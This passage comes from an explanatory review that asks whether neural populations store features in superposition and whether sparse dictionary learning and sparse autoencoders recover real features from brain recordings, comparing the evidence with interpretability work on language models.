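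The choice can decide whether a population is in superposition. Take two neurons that fire at rates a + ab and b + ab.

| a | b | ab | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the features are a and b, the two nonlinearly mixed neurons carry two variables, and there is no superposition. If ab is a third feature, the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which overlap. A decoder can still recover all three features by computing ab as ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1)/3 and subtracting it from each rate to get a and b. The three-feature description meets the formal definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use, although the neurons have not changed.

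The choice also affects how sparse the features are. When the animal sees a face and hears a voice, all three features in the second description are present. If we relabel them "face alone", "voice alone" and "both", at most one is present at a time. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a related point, that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature.

The number of possible features grows quickly if combinations of variables count as features. Ten two-valued variables give 10 features on their own, 55 with every pair added, and 1,023 with every combination. A population of 100 neurons could give each feature its own dimension under the first two counts, but not under the third. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* raises the same difficulty for large language models, since the number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of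 basic features. It considers the reply that networks represent many of these combinations as an accidental by-product of other computations.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a layer with random, untrained weights is wide enough, a weighted sum of its outputs can give the AND of any pair of its inputs with small error, as long as few inputs are active at once. The required width depends mainly on the desired precision and only weakly on the number of inputs. Something similar may happen in brains. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* describes a model in which random wiring and strongly nonlinear dendrites are enough to make neurons selective for combinations of three or four inputs. So decoding a combination from a population does not show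 that the population sets aside any capacity for it.

Decoding can also find a feature that is simpler than any in the code. Olah considers a code with one neuron for each coloured shape. A linear probe can detect "red" perfectly by adding up the activity of the neurons for red triangles, red squares and so on, but he does not think the code has a "red" feature. A stricter rule would count a property as a feature only if later neurons use it, but testing this requires interventions, and most studies of mixed selectivity have only recordings.

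### Why a recording of a few hundred cells cannot settle the matter

Even with an agreed list of features, an experimenter has to compare the number of features with the number of neurons in the area, not the number recorded, because recording only some of the neurons can make an ordinary code look like superposition. Suppose four neurons carry four features, each of which raises or lowers a neuron's rate by 1.

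| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Feature B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Feature C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature D | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The overlap between two features is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For A and B this is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and it is also 0 for every other pair. All four directions are therefore at right angles, so there is no superposition. But if the experimenter records only the first three neurons, the overlap between A and B becomes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, out of a possible 3, and the four features appear to overlap in three dimensions.

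The effect can be much larger than any real overlap. Imagine an area of a million neurons in which each feature involves a random pattern across the whole area. If an experimenter records 500 of them, two features at right angles in the full population will typically show an overlap of about 1/√500, or 0.045, where 1 means identical directions. Now suppose that the area really does hold ten million features in superposition. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total overlap of n directions in m dimensions, from which it follows that the average squared overlap is at least

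(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

With ten million features and a million neurons, this is about 0.0000009, so a typical overlap could be as low as 0.001. The false overlap due to sampling would be almost fifty times larger.

The number of stimuli also limits how many features an experiment can reveal. The 2013 experiment on monkeys that remembered two objects had far fewer conditions than neurons, so it could not have revealed more features than neurons even at maximum dimensionality.

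Superposition would be easier to demonstrate where researchers can count all the cells or fibres that carry a signal. According to one proposal, brain areas compress their activity to send it over a limited number of nerve fibres. If so, those fibres would be a better place to look for superposition than the inside of a large area.

### The expansion of V1

Anatomy is more informative than any recording about whether neurons are scarce in V1. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* estimates how many neurons respond to a stimulus covering one square degree of a primate's visual field, three degrees from the centre of gaze. The estimate is about 6,500 retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres carry signals out of the eye, and about 9,000 neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays those signals to the cortex. The number of neurons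 therefore changes little on the way to V1.

V1 has far more neurons than inputs. *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* calculates the number of inputs from the magnocellular pathway, one of the main routes from the eye to the cortex. The LGN has about 160 magnocellular cells per square degree of the visual field. A hypercolumn, a block of cortex half a millimetre across, covers about a sixteenth of a square degree, so it receives input from about ten of these cells. The layer that receives this input has about 4,000 neurons per hypercolumn, according to *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, or about 400 for each input cell. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a ratio of at least 200 for V1 as a whole.

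V1 has so many neurons that it doesn't need to compress its input. This looks more like sparse coding as neuroscientists usually understand it. In the equation y = Wz, V1 neurons would then correspond to the long list z, and their LGN input to the short list y.

This makes superposition in V1 less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ten input cells that are each either active or silent can form 1,024 patterns, and many more if their timing and firing rates also count. V1 could therefore represent more features than it has neurons, even though it has far more neurons than inputs. The argument also doesn't apply to later areas, which may have a different ratio of neurons to inputs.

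### Sparse responses in V1

Superposition works only if few features are present at once. Nobody can count the features in a photograph, but Tang and colleagues counted the neurons that responded to pieces of photographs in two awake macaques. They used calcium imaging to record 1,225 neurons in one monkey and 982 in the other, in a patch of V1's second layer 0.85 millimetres across. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while they saw 2,250 pieces of natural photographs, each shown for one second at least three times.

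On average, 0.49% of the neurons in the first monkey (6.0 neurons) and 0.42% in the second (4.1 neurons) responded to an image at more than half of their own maximum. One neuron responded most when its receptive field covered the lower rim of a cat's eye, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred this kind of curve.

Tang and colleagues also calculated what share of the images drove each neuron above half its maximum, and got averages of 0.49% and 0.41% for the two monkeys. They took this to suggest that sparse activity in the population accompanies selectivity in single neurons. But the average share of images per neuron must equal the average share of neurons per image, because both count the same pairs of a neuron and an image that drove it above half its maximum. The first monkey had about 13,500 such pairs, or six neurons per image and eleven images per neuron.

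The strong responses carry a lot of information. A decoder that had to pick the right image out of 2,250 was correct 54% of the time for the first monkey and 38% for the second, compared with 0.04% by chance. When Tang and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28% and 21%. When they removed the strongest 0.5%, accuracy fell by about half. However, the decoder needed the top 40% of responses in the first monkey, and the top 30% in the second, to reach 99% of its full accuracy.

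The strong responses look more like a code with dedicated neurons than a compressed one. In superposition, each feature usually involves several neurons, so neurons are active more often than features are present. Suppose an image contains ten features and each one strongly drives a different group of neurons. If 0.5% of neurons respond strongly, each feature accounts for only 0.05%, less than one neuron in a sample of 1,225.

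Superposition is also less useful to a brain if neural activity takes a lot of energy. Elhage and colleagues suggest, based on preliminary tests, that superposition would offer no advantage if a network were limited by how many units were active instead of how many it contained. Brains face both limits, but spikes use a great deal of energy. Tang and colleagues cite an estimate that, for this reason, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any area should be substantially active at once.

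There might still be superposition among the weaker responses, below the half-maximum threshold. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compute absolute values, many units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a unit looks pure when strongly active and polysemantic when weakly active. V1 neurons could be similar, since the decoder needed many weaker responses for full accuracy, but Tang and colleagues did not test what those responses represent. Their results therefore count against superposition only for the strong responses. They are not evidence for or against nonlinear mixing, because a neuron that prefers a particular curve could be pure for that curve or a nonlinear mixture of simpler properties.

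### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressive image

Another group of researchers found many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 that are not sparse in this way. They recorded spikes with silicon probes while monkeys viewed thousands of natural images, then fitted networks to predict each neuron's responses. The networks predicted 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 accurately enough to be used. They ran 1.2 million photographs through these networks to find the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron, and also synthesized images for both extremes.

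Some neurons were nearly silent for most images and fired strongly for a few. Many others had a substantial baseline firing rate that one kind of image raised and another lowered. In V1, the suppressive images could differ from the preferred stripes in spacing and texture as well as orientation. In V4, they contained different contours, colours or textures from the preferred images. A neuron's least activating images resembled one another about as closely as its most activating ones did, so the suppression was specific. The same pattern appeared in mice.

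For the less sparse V4 neurons, the researchers tried to predict the model's response to an image from how similar the image was to a neuron's most and least activating images. This explained 23% of the variance, compared with 4% when they used random images instead. They also checked the extremes against recorded responses to a small set of test images, but they did not show the synthesized images to the same neurons, as a full inception loop would require.

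These results conflict less with those of Tang and colleagues than they seem to. Electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells, whereas the imaging covered almost all the neurons in one patch of a single layer. Counting responses above half-maximum also ignores any dip below baseline.

A neuron with a preferred and a suppressive image could be storing two features in one dimension. Let its rate relative to baseline be

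h = f₁ − f₂

where each feature is 0 or 1. A positive value means that the first feature is present and a negative value means that the second is. The code fails only when both are present and cancel out. Shi and colleagues analyze this case for features that occur independently with probability p. Reading the positive and negative parts separately explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each feature, which is about 95% if p is 5%. A linear readout can never explain more than half.

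But the neuron might represent a single feature with two ends, like a scale from smooth to rough. Its response changes gradually between the two extremes, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers found no consistent relation between the preferred and suppressive images, which makes a simple scale less likely. They also found that images that excite one neuron often suppress others, even in another monkey. If many neurons share a set of features, the area may well have fewer features than neurons.

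The researchers compared their neurons to those with nonlinear mixed selectivity because both might let a population represent more. But a response that changes roughly linearly between two extremes is not evidence of nonlinear mixing. The study therefore doesn't specifically support either nonlinear mixing or superposition. To distinguish them, researchers would have to present the two features separately and together.

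### An experiment that could tell them apart

Such an experiment needs two features, A and B, that the researchers have defined without using the responses of the same neurons. The animal sees A alone, B alone, both and neither. For each neuron, the interaction is

(response to both) − (response to A) − (response to B) + (response to neither)

The interaction is 0 for a neuron that adds the two features and 1 for the product neuron ab. An interaction could also appear if neurons generally fire less when an image contains more features. If this reduction divides every neuron's firing rate by the same amount, researchers can estimate that amount and correct for it.

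Researchers would also need to measure interference. They could train a readout to detect A using images without B, then test it on images that contain only B. Any signal for A that remains after averaging over many repeats is interference and not noise.

| Measurement | Superposition | Nonlinear mixing | Rotated code without superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between A and B | Close to zero, apart from thresholds | Large in many neurons | Close to zero, apart from thresholds |
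| False signal for A when only B is present, as the number of recorded neurons grows | Levels off above zero for overlapping features | Can fall to zero | Falls to zero |
| Errors in reading A as more features appear together | Increase | Depend on which combinations the neurons represent | Need not increase |

The second row of the table offers a way around the sampling problem, because false overlap shrinks as researchers include more neurons, from about 0.1 with 100 neurons to 0.01 with 10,000, while real overlap remains. Even with the 75,000 neurons that researchers have imaged in one mouse, false overlap would be about 0.004, so the test could reveal fairly strong overlap but miss a very efficient form of superposition. A population might also combine superposition with nonlinear mixing, and would then show both interference and interactions.

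The animal's task should matter too. In 2015, Orhan and Ma modelled neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. Shi and colleagues report that this mixing made each stimulus harder to recover, and did so more than halving the strength of the responses or doubling the noise relative to the mean. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that depend on a combination of the stimuli. Their model did not allow the kind of threshold that removes interference in the toy networks, so superposition could be less harmful than their model implies. Researchers could test the effect of the task by training animals either to report A and B separately or to report only whether both are present.

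In a causal version of the experiment, researchers would add activity along the direction for A and check whether the animal reports A when it isn't there. If B's direction overlaps with A's and later brain areas use both directions, the animal should also report B more often, by an amount the researchers could predict from the overlap before stimulating.

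## Whether sparse dictionary learning finds real features in neural recordings

Showing an animal two features separately and together can test only features that researchers have already thought of. Sparse dictionary learning could provide other candidates because it looks for features in the neural activity itself, but researchers still need a way to tell which ones the brain uses.

### Neurons as dictionary elements

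Olshausen and Field first used the method to explain why V1 neurons have the receptive fields they do. They started from Horace Barlow's hypothesis that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active as possible. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) describes Olshausen and Field's model. In it, x is a small patch of a photograph, z lists the activities of the model's neurons, and each column of D is the pattern of light and dark that one neuron contributes to the reconstruction. Training first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse set of activities that reconstructs the patch well. It then changes the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps.

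After training on natural images, the columns become small striped patterns, each with its own position, orientation and stripe width, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The model was not trained on neural recordings, so the similarity is good evidence that sparseness has something to do with how V1 works. But Hubel and Wiesel had described simple cells decades earlier, so the model only explained a result that was already known.

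The likeness also depends on how the model penalizes activity. Penalizing the sum of the coefficients makes them too small, which is why the best coefficient for the pattern (3, 4) was 4.5 instead of 5. A penalty of 1 for each active element, whatever its strength, would give 5. Rentzeperis and colleagues compared several penalties on 137 natural images. At the same sparseness, a model with the usual penalty needed ten times as many neurons to reconstruct the images as well as a model whose penalty came close to counting active neurons. The penalties closer to counting also produced a mixture of sharply and broadly tuned neurons, as in V1, with less loss of accuracy. They conclude that V1 seems to limit the number of active neurons more than it limits their total activity.

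### Neurons as the data

Interpretability researchers apply the same mathematics to artificial networks. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), x is the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest of three dictionaries had about 34 million elements. On average, fewer than 300 were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity. One element responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of the elements in this dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

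Neuroscientists who apply the method to recordings are using it in this second way.

| | Olshausen and Field's model | Language models | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (x) | Pixels of an image patch | Activities of units | Activities of neurons or voxels |
| Coefficients (z) | Activities of model neurons | Strengths of features | Strengths of features |
| Elements (columns of D) | Receptive fields | Directions across units | Directions across neurons or voxels |
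| What is assumed to be sparse | Neurons | Features | Features |
| A direct check | Compare the elements with recorded receptive fields | Change a feature and observe the output | Stimulate a pattern and observe the animal |

Applying sparse dictionary learning to neural recordings removes the simplest check on the elements it finds. Olshausen and Field's elements correspond to neurons, so a physiologist can compare them with measurements of real neurons. When the neurons are the data, each element is a pattern across many of them, and no electrode can record its strength separately.

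The two uses also require conflicting assumptions about V1. If its neurons are already a sparse code, a second dictionary fitted to their activity should find little to separate. Suppose two neurons never fire together and produce patterns such as (3, 0) and (0, 4). Elements that each stand for one neuron reproduce the first pattern with a penalty of 3. With elements rotated by 45°, the same pattern takes 2.12 of each, for a penalty of 4.24, so the penalty favors one element per neuron. Researchers could therefore count the neurons that contribute substantially to each element. If most elements in V1 involve only one neuron, the original view that the neurons are themselves a sparse code is the better description there.

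### Clusters in visual cortex

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* looked for interpretable directions in an image network and then in three sets of brain recordings. To score interpretability without asking people about every direction, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues used an index that averages the pairwise similarity of the five images in a dataset that most strongly excite a direction. A direction scores high if all five images show fur and low if they mix cats and cars. They measured similarity in three ways: by average colour, by shared category labels, and by a perceptual measure that compares how an image network responds to the two images.

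Researchers checked the perceptual measure using an experiment in which people saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images would also excite it. A program that chose the new image most similar to one of the nine exciting images agreed fairly well with people for the early layers of the network ResNet50, with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It matched people less well in later layers, which is a weakness when researchers use the index on IT, a late visual area.

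The study mainly used K-means clustering to find directions. K-means sorts activity patterns into K groups by assigning each pattern to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its patterns, and repeating. The final centres serve as the directions. In a layer of 256 units, these directions scored higher than the units, and it made no difference whether K was 128, 256 or 512. A sparse autoencoder also scored higher than the units but lower than K-means, with a best average of −0.0188 against −0.0159 on the index's arbitrary scale. Because the study relied mainly on K-means, it is only indirect evidence about sparse autoencoders in the brain.

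Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues then applied K-means to recordings that other groups had made.

| Recordings | Images | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 449 sites in monkey IT | 447 faces and 932 other objects | Clusters for faces, keyboard keys and round objects, among others. The gain over single sites was at least as large as in the network. |
| 159 neurons in a monkey face area | 2,100 greyscale faces of people and monkeys | Clusters were more interpretable than single neurons. |
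| fMRI of 8 people | 9,000 to 10,000 photographs each | Clusters were more interpretable than voxels in every area of the one person examined for this, and more similar between people and between sessions. |

They also added the activities of pairs of neurons and compared the index for the sum with the higher of the two neurons' separate scores. Most sums were less interpretable than the better neuron alone, but some were considerably more interpretable. The 449 sites form 100,576 pairs, so the largest improvements partly reflect the number of pairs searched. The general pattern is more informative. In both the neural recordings and the artificial network, units that were already interpretable gained least from a partner.

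### A disagreement about face neurons

The face recordings came from Irina Higgins and others, who had used them in 2021 to argue that single neurons represent separate properties of faces. They trained 400 versions of a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The training encouraged each number to represent a separate factor, such as the direction of the head or the lighting. In networks that separated the factors better, individual numbers matched individual recorded neurons more closely.

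Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues found the same relationship but reached a different conclusion. Their clusters scored even higher than single neurons on measures of how well the factors were separated. They suggest that single neurons sometimes align with a factor, but groups of neurons align with it more closely.

Both findings could be true without any single neuron mixing factors. Suppose four neurons respond only to head direction, each with independent noise as large as its signal. Each neuron's correlation with head direction is then 0.71. Averaging the four cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the correlation to 0.89, so the group looks better aligned than any of its neurons even though each represents only one factor. To rule this out, researchers could record more repeats of each face, or compare each cluster with a group of neurons that share the same preference.

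Noise may also explain part of the fMRI result, because a direction that combines many voxels will usually be more stable across sessions than one noisy voxel. A cluster of voxels, like a single voxel, is weak evidence about individual neurons.

### Interpretable directions and superposition

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues say their results suggest that the brain may use superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons. But a rotated code would also produce interpretable directions that do not line up with neurons. In the network, they focused on 256 clusters for 256 units, so that comparison does not require more features than units.

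K-means is also poorly suited to this question because it assigns each image to one cluster, whereas superposition involves several features that are present together and add up. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* classes both K-means and dictionary learning as matrix factorization. Both approximate the data as Dz, but K-means allows only one nonzero coefficient in z for each image.

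This restriction can create interpretable directions where there is no superposition. If one neuron responds to faces and another to hats, a face alone produces the pattern (1, 0), a hat alone produces (0, 1), and a face with a hat produces (1, 1). With three clusters, K-means finds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The images that most strongly activate the third direction all show faces with hats, so they resemble each other more than the images that most strongly activate the face neuron, which include faces with and without hats. The index goes up, and K-means has found three overlapping interpretable directions, even though the neurons represent only two features, one each.

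The same analysis found a similar gap in an untrained network. Its clusters were already more interpretable than its units, though mainly by colour, and training shifted this advantage towards object categories. Part of the gap must therefore come from the images, the architecture or the clustering method rather than from learning, so a comparable gap in monkey IT is weak evidence that the brain learned to store features in superposition.

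### A sparse autoencoder inside a model of the recordings

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) fitted a sparse autoencoder to a model of neural recordings rather than to the recordings themselves. The model, POYO+, is a transformer, like most language models. It was trained on calcium recordings from 256 mice to predict what each mouse was seeing and doing. The researchers focused on V1 and on stripes drifting in eight directions at five temporal frequencies.

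The autoencoder was placed just before the model's final step. It expanded 64 numbers into 192 possible elements and kept only the largest coefficients. The best version kept 20 and reproduced the model's activity with an R² of 0.885. With this sparse description, accuracy on both direction and temporal frequency fell from about 45% to a little over 40%, where chance is 12.5% for direction and 20% for frequency. The R² for running speed fell from 0.57 to about 0.52. The sparse description therefore loses some information but keeps most of what the model uses.

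The elements were more selective than the model's original numbers. A typical element was active for 40% of the combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90% for a typical original number. However, these tuning maps plot activity against the direction and frequency that POYO+ predicted, which often differ from what the mouse saw, so they show what the elements contribute to the prediction.

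Freeman and colleagues also asked whether the elements reflected cell types. The recorded cells were VIP inhibitory neurons in some mice and SST inhibitory neurons in others. Across eight separately trained autoencoders, elements associated with VIP cells had more and larger negative links to direction than elements associated with SST cells. This matches earlier evidence that VIP cells have stronger directional tuning. The comparison is one of the study's better checks because the researchers stated what they expected from known biology.

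They then set selected elements to zero. Across twelve autoencoders, removing the elements that preferred 0° mainly reduced the model's accuracy at 0°. Removing elements associated with SST cells lowered the accuracy of identifying those cells from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not significantly affect the accuracy of identifying VIP cells. Some elements carried information about both cell types, so the separation was incomplete.

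These interventions change only the model, so they are causal tests of how POYO+ makes predictions. The mouse's brain might use the same information differently or not at all. In the cell-type result, for example, cell type reflects which neurons the experimenters made visible. A mouse watching stripes has no evident need to represent it, but representing it can help a model process recordings from many mice. Sparse elements can therefore be selective and causally important inside the model without corresponding to anything the animal perceives or computes.

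### Dictionaries for human brain scans

The most extensive direct application is to fMRI. Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, fitted sparse autoencoders to responses from the same eight people whose scans Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had used. This differs from work such as *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which extracts features from an artificial network and matches them to voxels afterwards. Wasserman and colleagues treated each visual area separately and compared the autoencoders with single voxels and three older methods:

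- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the most variance.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) finds components that are as statistically independent as possible.
- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) adds up patterns without allowing negative amounts.

To interpret an element, the researchers collected the images that activated it most. AI models described these images and suggested what they had in common, which produced a list of about 1,300 concepts such as "open mouth". Other automated steps recorded which concepts applied to each image. An element's score for a concept is the share of its top 0.2% of images that show the concept, adjusted for rare concepts. The researchers chose the best pairs of elements and concepts on half of the images and measured their scores on the other half, which guards against chance matches.

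Each person had seen only about 10,000 images, so the team also used an artificial network to predict responses to another 120,000. The table gives the number of concepts that scored above 0.5, averaged across people.

| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 104 | 219 |

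On measured data alone, sparse autoencoders clearly did best. With the predicted responses, ICA did almost as well. In another comparison, the researchers trained every method on the combined data but selected images using only measured responses. ICA accounted for 10.4% of the concepts, compared with 5.6% for a single autoencoder and 8.2% for several pooled together. The advantage of sparse autoencoders evidently depends on how researchers train and test them.

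The predicted responses also complicate the interpretation. They outnumber the measured responses by about twelve to one, and a network computes them from the image, so an element learned from this mixture may partly describe that network. Wasserman and colleagues checked their explanations on measured responses too, but the final score averages the results for measured and predicted responses.

Their tests of sparseness and dictionary size are more informative about superposition. With four elements per voxel, raising the sparseness penalty from zero to its highest setting increased the share of concepts from 18.2% to 25.0%. At that setting, a dictionary with half as many elements as voxels reached 22.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the coefficients sparse rather than from having more elements than voxels.

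Some results agree with independent knowledge of the brain. Elements in an area known for processing bodies were selective for hands, jumping and particular sports. Elements in an area known for processing scenes distinguished landscapes from commercial buildings and stone architecture. The autoencoder's elements also covered more compact patches of cortex than those of other methods, although the autoencoder received no information about voxel locations. However, neighbouring voxels share some of their signal, so any method that groups similar voxels might produce somewhat compact patches.

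Wasserman and colleagues also checked whether different people had the same concepts in the same area. For pairs of people, the overlap ranged from 67% to 84% in nine higher visual areas. They compared this with the overlap after randomly reassigning areas to people, and the difference was statistically significant in only two areas. Across all eight people, the overlap was lower but exceeded chance in six areas. Many concepts evidently appear in several areas, so a high overlap is less informative than it looks. They say that definitive validation of the new representations will need targeted experiments.

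### Factors in neurons and motor cortex

Researchers factorized recordings of single neurons well before sparse autoencoders became popular. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences*, for example, describes a method that finds sequences of firing. In rat hippocampus, the method recovered sequences already known from averaging over trials, which is a useful check. *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* describes a method that breaks a neuron's response on a single trial into a few brief events. In dopamine neurons, it separated a signal for how noticeable an event was from one for how far a reward differed from expectation.

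*NLDisco: A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*, by Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, takes the idea more directly from interpretability research and provides software that fits sparse networks to neural recordings. It reports that the software recovers the true features of a synthetic dataset. This check is necessary, but the synthetic data may not reflect how a brain generates its activity.

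Sparse component analysis has produced more detailed results. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, designed it to find factors, which are activity patterns shared by many neurons, that become active at different times. It minimizes

||W(X − XUV)||² + λ₁||XU||₁ + λ₂||VVᵀ − I||²

X has a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. Multiplying X by U gives the strength of each factor at each moment, and V converts these strengths back into predicted activity. The first term measures the prediction error, with W weighting quiet periods so that they still count. The second term favours factors that are seldom active, and the third favours factors whose directions are at right angles. Because the method normally uses fewer factors than neurons and discourages overlap between factors, the factors it finds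 in mixed neurons aren't evidence of superposition.

Sparse dictionary learning can return false factors when the real ones overlap too much in time. If two factors are each active at strength 1 for 100 milliseconds, their total activity is 200, however long they overlap. Directions rotated by 45° would instead give a total of 1.41 at every moment when either factor is active, or 1.41 × (200 − t) overall, where t is the overlap in milliseconds. This is smaller than 200 once t exceeds about 58, so the sparsest answer is then a false pair of factors, one for what the real factors share and the other for how they differ.

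The limitation is partly unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method that only reconstructs the activity can reliably separate two features that always occur together. An experimenter has to create conditions in which one occurs without the other.

Within that limit, the method recovered the correct factors from 50 simulated neurons with completely mixed responses, while PCA, ICA and NMF did not do so consistently. In recordings from monkeys that reached for targets, it separated preparation from movement without using information about when either took place. These two sets of factors matched those that other researchers had already found by dividing the trials by hand. Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, notes that the work has since appeared in *Neuron*.

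Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, applied sparse component analysis to a much larger recording. Two monkeys pushed on a fixed handle, and their force controlled the height of a Pac-Man figure on a screen. They had to follow paths that required steady, rising, falling or oscillating force, with 12 patterns for one monkey and 11 for the other. The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in the first monkey and 864 in the second.

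Although the monkeys pushed in only one direction, it took more than 75 principal components to explain 90% of the variance in their neural activity. Sparse component analysis found about 26 factors in one monkey and 24 in the other. On average, each force pattern engaged about seven factors in the first monkey and six in the second. Some factors were active mainly when force rose slowly, and others during fast oscillations. A slow oscillation engaged the factors for slow rises and then those for slow falls, as expected if the brain reuses parts of a skill.

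Amematsro and colleagues also recorded 134 motor units, each of which reflects the spikes of one motor neuron in the spinal cord. Four principal components explained 90% of the variance in their activity. The same method found no sparse factors in these recordings, even with a stronger penalty that made the reconstruction worse. The method therefore does not automatically produce sparse factors like those found in motor cortex. But motor unit activity is much simpler than cortical activity, so a harder test would use simulated activity that is as varied as cortical activity but contains no sparse factors.

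In a further experiment, the monkeys learned an upside-down version of the game. They produced nearly the same forces in both versions, but their neural activity occupied different regions and directions. This result, which doesn't depend on sparse component analysis, supports the idea that the activity reflects the skill in use as well as the force. The number of factors is still far below the number of neurons, although the researchers say there may be more factors than they could detect.

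### Random networks and unstable dictionaries

The results on untrained networks also apply to sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) fitted them to language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, some trained and others with random weights. A language model explained each sampled element, and the researchers tested whether the explanation could identify the text that activated the element. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially large ones. When the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise, the scores fell to near chance.

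One possible reason is that text already consists of sparse features, such as individual words, and a random network preserves them. Elements from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while elements in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The usual interpretability score did not reflect this difference. The problem is not universal. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

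Photographs also contain sparse features, so the same thing could happen in recordings from visual cortex. Wasserman and colleagues' test of shared concepts doesn't rule this out, because it reassigns areas between people but keeps the relationship between images and responses. Researchers can't randomize the connections of a monkey's brain, but they could simulate neurons whose responses are random combinations of simple image properties, with the same number of neurons, noise and number of images as the real recordings. A dictionary fitted to the simulated responses would show how much interpretability to expect without any learned features, and only interpretability above that baseline would be evidence about the brain.

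A second difficulty is that features depend on the size of the dictionary. In the earlier example of two neurons that respond to faces and hats, representing a face with a hat by separate face and hat elements has a total penalty of 2, while a single element for the combination has a penalty of 1.41. A dictionary with room for a third element will therefore tend to add "face with hat" and leave the face element inactive when a hat is present. Researchers call this feature absorption. The larger dictionary then has more elements than there are neurons, although the neurons have not changed.

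Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably elements respond to all the text they should in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated an element, then checked whether the new passages activated it too. In a dictionary with a million elements, 1,347 of the elements they tested had highly interpretable examples, but 82 of these responded to at most half of the new passages. People rated 79% of a sample of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, nearly the same as the 83% for passages that did activate the element. Elements in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average. A neuroscientist who looks only at the images that activate an element most strongly would miss such failures.

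The random starting point of training can also change a dictionary, but evidence from neural data is somewhat reassuring. When Wasserman and colleagues pooled separate runs of their autoencoder, the share of concepts found rose by only 0.7 percentage points, so a second run added few new ones. Freeman and colleagues obtained similar results across their autoencoders. Neither finding shows that each run learns the same individual elements, because different elements can lead to the same list of concepts.

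Neural recordings also provide far less data than is available for language models. A dictionary with four elements for each of the 449 sites in monkey IT would have 1,796 elements and 806,404 entries, but the dataset of 1,379 images contains only 619,171 measurements. A feature that appears in one image out of a thousand would appear about once in that dataset and ten times in a set of 10,000 images. An equally common feature would appear about 100,000 times in the 100 million tokens that Heap and colleagues used.

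With so few examples, noise on one trial can look like a rare feature. To guard against this, researchers could fit separate dictionaries to two halves of a recording and match their elements, then repeat the procedure after shuffling each neuron's responses across images. Elements that match no better than those from the shuffled data are probably noise. An element that passes this test may still not be visual, since a change in alertness can also affect many neurons consistently. Even elements that pass come from a small sample of neurons, which limits what they can reveal about the whole area.

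### Stimulating a recovered feature

To show that an element represents a concept, Templeton and colleagues required that the concept be reliably present when the element is active, and that changing the element's strength change the network's behavior in a corresponding way. The brain studies have mostly addressed the first requirement. Amematsro and colleagues passed current into motor cortex, which made muscles in the shoulder and upper arm contract, but they did this to confirm that they were recording from the arm region. To test what the factors contribute, they silenced some of them in a decoder, which made slowly rising forces harder to decode.

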